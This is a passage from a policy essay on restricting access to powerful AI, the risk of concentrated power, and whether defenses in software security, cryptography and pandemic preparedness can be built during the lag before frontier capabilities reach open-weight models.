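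Current evidence is far from showing that, since mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices complete laboratory work. Bostrom's system would also make restrictions on AI less necessary, because officers would look for the weapon rather than the software that helped design it.

### Concentrated power and dependent countries

Whoever enforces a lasting restriction also decides who may use the strongest AI. Officials could reward their allies and cut off their critics, and licensed companies would face less competition. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They oppose a single government project to build superintelligence and prefer a world in which several powers check one another. That protects people from domination by one state, but it would not stop governments from using AI against their own citizens.

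Forethought's two researchers considered extreme concentration of power much more likely than other catastrophes that would permanently damage civilization. Suppose, roughly in line with their guesses, that a lasting restriction cut the risk of those other catastrophes from 4% to 2% but raised the risk of concentrated power from 17% to 20%. If the outcomes were equally bad, the restriction would do more harm than good. Counting attacks from which civilization could recover would increase the benefit of preventing misuse, but a fairly small increase in the risk of concentrated power could still outweigh a large reduction in misuse.

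Research would suffer too, because outsiders can't examine the weights of a hosted model. Verified access would help established laboratories, but a new company or a small university in a poor country might find it much harder to prove it deserves access.

Under lasting restriction, most countries would depend on foreign suppliers. Pan and Cheng want any international scheme to consider developing countries' fair access to AI for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, but India stayed out because it considered the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair. An AI treaty could promise every country access to hosted models, but after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, governments would have good reason to doubt that promise.

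Countries would also have a stronger motive to break an AI treaty than the nuclear one. A country can become rich and well governed without nuclear weapons, but if AI does a growing share of the world's work, a country that depends on others for it could lose a lot of income along with its independence.

### Does wide access protect people from tyranny?

If only one government had very capable AI, it would depend less on soldiers and officials, who can now stop a coup by refusing orders. If citizens, courts, newspapers and smaller countries had strong models of their own, they could examine official claims, defend their computers and organize without asking permission. They could also keep using a downloaded model even if the government ordered hosted services to cut them off.

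This benefit is limited, because a government with a million chips can run far more copies of a model than its opponents can. Wide access also helps dictators who couldn't build such systems themselves, because they can use open-weight models to read their citizens' messages with no provider to object. Published weights therefore seem to protect people better against monopoly by a foreign state or a company than against their own government.

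The danger that restricting access could enable tyranny is as serious as the danger of misuse, and it might last longer, because a government with enough AI might be able to prevent any successful revolt. But citizens don't need help designing viruses to resist a dictator, so restricting only abilities like that would preserve most of the protection that wide access gives.

### Narrower restrictions

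A ban on publishing models that can substantially help someone cause a pandemic would affect far fewer people than a ban on strong models in general. It would have a partial legal basis in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty covers the risks from AI, but they doubt that the existing nuclear institutions could enforce such rules. Political conflict or the need for consensus keeps the main forums from acting, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has no mandate to monitor AI models.

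Pan and Cheng propose economic incentives instead. Developers would pay a tax that rose with a model's tested potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could offset it by funding or building tools that help prevent such attacks. Countries that didn't make their companies take precautions might face tariffs. These incentives could work well for companies that sell access to models, but they would do much less about a free model from a developer with little money, and nothing about an anonymous leak.

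Hendrycks and colleagues use the Biological Weapons Convention as a model for their proposed ban on releasing the weights of AI systems with a virologist's skills. That treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing it. A ban on publication would be easier to check, because a developer can't release a model to the whole world in secret. Governments would find out about a violation quickly, but too late to recall the files.

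The ban on publishing models could be limited to those that an agreed test shows can give practical biological help, and it could expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. Officials would then have to show regularly that the ban was still delaying access to something dangerous. Once small groups could train such a model themselves, the ban would do little to delay access, and legislators would have to choose between letting it expire and monitoring private computers.

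## Can societies prepare before capabilities spread?

Delaying access to a dangerous capability helps more if people use the time to build defenses. Well-staffed software companies can fix many flaws in the few months before open-weight models catch up. Hospitals, water companies and public health agencies usually need years, so they have to start before the capability exists.

### The adaptation buffer

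Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this buffer, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, because a few closed models can already do it. AISI likewise describes the 4-to-7-month lag it measured in hacking as time to prepare.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying public release and by forecasting new capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much unreleased models help novices with biology.

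Suppose defenders get *F* months of warning before a capability reaches the frontier, open-weight models then take *L* months to match it, and a policy delays their release by another *D* months. If a defense takes *B* months to build, people are exposed for

B − (F + L + D)

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. For instance, a water company might need 36 months to replace its outdated control systems. With a five-month lag, no warning and no extra delay, it is exposed for 31 months. A six-month delay cuts that to 25 months, and a year's warning as well cuts it to 13.

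Actual delays have been much shorter. Axios reports that when Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is enough time for a browser maker to ship a couple of updates, but it makes almost no difference to the water company.

Toner warns that the buffer could also disappear if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking.

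### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a method for finding defenses. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Release rules and chip controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, and takes as given what AI can do and who has it:

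- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage from an attempt that succeeds.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Governments can discourage such attacks by agreeing to track and prosecute these groups across borders, and by getting better at spotting intruders in a network before they do damage. Power companies can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and can warn one another about attacks in progress. If the grid still fails, backup generators keep hospitals running, and engineers who have practiced restarting the grid can restore it sooner.

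Avoidance, defense and remedies can together greatly reduce the expected damage even if none is very effective alone. If avoidance prevented a third of attempts, defense stopped half of the rest, and remedies halved the damage from those that succeeded, the expected damage would fall by five-sixths. These numbers are invented, and Bernardi and colleagues do not estimate how well any of the measures would work. Remedies have a clear practical advantage because nobody has to predict the method of attack; a hospital's generator works equally well after a cyberattack or a storm.

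Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, and measures the result. Carrying out the response may be the slowest part. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments and companies have to agree on what to do and find the money and skilled staff to do it, and some measures also require other countries to cooperate.

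Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted early by paying for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. According to *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), a DARPA competition showed that AI systems could find and patch flaws automatically.

### Favoring defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants society to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, an approach he calls "d/acc", short mainly for "defensive acceleration". His examples include cleaner indoor air, early disease detection and more secure software. Such defenses protect everyone without requiring an authority to decide who can be trusted with AI, so they avoid much of the concentration of power that lasting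 restrictions on access would bring.

The proposal's main weakness is timing. Cleaner air in every school would make an engineered virus less dangerous, but refitting the buildings takes years, and dangerous AI may arrive first. Buterin accepted this problem in a January 2025 follow-up essay. He suggested that, if stronger measures became necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. That would lengthen the buffer far more than holding back one model, but it would require controls on chips that the United States and China have not agreed to.

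Defensive technology is also hard to keep purely defensive, because an attacker can use the same program that a power company uses to find flaws. Nouri favors a type of AI that is less useful for attacks: models that learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something changes. For example, a model trained on the usual readings from a power grid might detect an intruder before any equipment fails. Someone still has to install such a model and respond to its alarms, and Nouri thinks small utilities, schools and local governments will need tested tools, instructions and public support.

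### How a security fix can help attackers

Hacking is the best test of the buffer so far, because both attackers and defenders can use new models immediately. Mozilla has fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have too much code to check completely. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders might eventually reach the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where attackers have almost no flaws left to exploit.

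Societies haven't yet prepared. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla may have written some of the flawed code after the earlier search, so the number doesn't show how many old flaws remain.

Fixing a flaw also creates a short-term danger. Mozilla publishes its code, including security fixes that have not yet reached users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, working on its own, used such fixes to break into all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The model had only the information that was public when each version came out,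 and up to 48 hours to build an attack. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user could have lost passwords and private files just by opening a malicious web page.

Some details of the experiment are encouraging. Building the test environment and running early trials cost more than $100,000, although a criminal could spread that cost over many attacks. For the latest versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 more of computing. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

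Results from closed frontier models gave some warning of this. Anthropic had reported that Mythos built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that defenders used to have time after a fix came out because building an attack from it was slow, specialized work, and that most of this time is now gone.

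Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack, a weekly schedule can leave users exposed for up to five days. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Browser makers can do both within the buffer because most browsers update themselves.

### Flaws found, fixed and installed

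Defenders elsewhere are falling behind on repairs. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers are known to exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, doubling the total number of flaws would double the number exploited, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. But there is no sign that attackers have become able to use most of the flaws AI finds, and it is better for a defender to report a flaw first than for only an attacker to know about it.

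The bigger problem is the backlog of unfixed flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing program gives selected defenders early access to its models to find and fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the program's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% are fixed. The true share could be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have repaired flaws without the ledger showing it.

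Checking possible flaws also takes time. While Anthropic staff were confirming and reporting the first flaw Claude found in Firefox, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla has the engineers to sort through such a list, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

After someone fixes a flaw, customers still have to install the fix. Suppose AI finds 90% of the dangerous flaws in a program, its maker fixes 80% of those in time, and half of the customers install the fixes. On average, a customer is protected against 36% of the flaws. A model that found every flaw would raise this to only 40%, while getting 90% of customers to install the fixes would raise it to 65%. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn makes the same point about the whole industry, arguing that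 frontier models can now find and repair flaws quickly and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The agency blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. Much of this equipment is hard to fix quickly. A hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an examination, and some machines will never get another update because the maker has stopped supporting them, so the hospital has to replace them or disconnect them from the network.

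### The December 2026 cryptography warning

The clearest case of a buffer in use began in the first week of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

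The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are already available as a replacement. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

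This is roughly what Toner recommends, and the two companies may well finish in time. If other developers were as far behind in cryptography as open-weight models are in hacking, they could find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027. Nobody has measured the lag for this kind of research, so it could be longer. It could also be shorter, because two companies made the discovery separately and everyone else now knows from their announcement that there is something to find.

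Most organizations will take much longer:

- Google aims to finish its own switch by 2029, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.
- New purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, but that leaves the equipment already in use.
- Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Otto instead reports that an executive order moved the overall deadline from 2035 to 2030.

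It is already too late to protect some secrets. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so they can read it later. A new encryption standard protects future messages but not the copies adversaries already have.

The defense was available only because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST began searching for new methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. If the companies had found these weaknesses in 2016, a buffer of several months would have been far too short to design a replacement.

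The replacement cryptography may itself need replacing. That same week, Anthropic published separate research that made it "somewhat less confident" in the long-term strength of the mathematics behind two of the new standards, Otto reports. NIST (2026) examined the results and remains confident in the standards. Organizations should still build systems that let them change the cryptography again without replacing everything else. A security executive told Otto that this will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff.

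### Why pandemic defenses take longer

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner argued that the buffer for this capability had therefore already begun. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models later found no clear gain for novices, so the warning probably came early, which helps defenders if they use the extra time.

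Societies have prepared unevenly. DNA synthesis screening is the defense closest to being ready. Many biologists order custom DNA from specialized companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The software exists and a company can install it within months, but getting every company to use it has taken far longer. The industry's largest firms formed a group for voluntary screening in 2009. A US executive order in October 2023 led to rules that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered those rules replaced within 90 days, then missed the deadline.

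Voluntary screening of DNA orders leaves large gaps. In a test that researchers at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. But screening can improve quickly when someone finds a weakness. Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in the journal *Science* in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening software. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

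Early detection gives people more time to respond after an attack. If infections double every three and a half days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner will have infected one-sixteenth as many people. The United States set up a national program to test sewage for the COVID-19 virus in September 2020, about nine months after the first known cases. Most such programs look for diseases that scientists already know. Finding an unfamiliar virus requires sequencing much more of the genetic material in each sample, and building a network that can do this in many countries would take years.

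Governments can stockpile protective equipment without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. A good reusable respirator works against almost any airborne virus and can be stored for years. Yet in March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that medical workers would need in a severe pandemic. If factories made 2 million respirators a month, a government that wanted 50 million would wait just over two years, so it has to order them long before an attack. The stockpiles have to reach power, water and food workers as well as nurses, or essential services could fail.

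Scientists can't make a vaccine for a new virus until they have seen it. Before capabilities spread, governments can prepare factories, trial networks and designs that work for many viruses, but they can't finish the vaccine itself. The fastest response so far was to COVID-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, about 11 months later. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the 11 months to 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department canceled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been quickest to develop.

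### Preparation times against the lag

The next table compares these preparation times with a lag of 4 to 7 months. The figures for old equipment, respirators and detection networks are rough judgments. The table uses a lag from hacking because nobody has measured one for biology.

| Defense | Time to put in place | Ready within the lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser updates | About a week | Yes |
| New cryptography at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 7 months from the announcement | Probably |
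| New cryptography across the US government | 4 to 9 years | No |
| Replacing old equipment in hospitals and utilities | Several years | No |
| DNA screening at one company | Months | Probably |
| DNA screening required by law | More than two years in the United States | No |
| A large stockpile of respirators | 1 to 3 years | Only if orders come early |
| A detection network for unknown viruses | Several years | No |
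| A vaccine against a new virus | 11 months to authorization, longer to reach everyone | Cannot start before the outbreak |

Extending the lag to two years would give governments time to build some respirator stockpiles and perhaps pass a screening law, but not to complete most of the other preparations. For those, starting early matters more than delaying release, and governments already know enough to start. For example, they can stockpile respirators for hospitals without predicting exactly which virus someone will make.

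A defense that arrives late still reduces the risk in every later year, so a slow program that governments keep funding could do more good over a decade than a fast one they cancel after the first year without an incident.

Stronger frontier models will shorten some of these times. They may find flaws in a water company's software in an afternoon or design a candidate vaccine in a day. But the company's managers still have to approve a shutdown for repairs, and the vaccine still has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Access to a model one generation ahead of the attacker's doesn't help a defender until someone pays for it, checks its work and makes the changes it recommends. Large software companies already do this. A small water company with two technicians probably won't unless a government or a larger supplier does most of the work for it.
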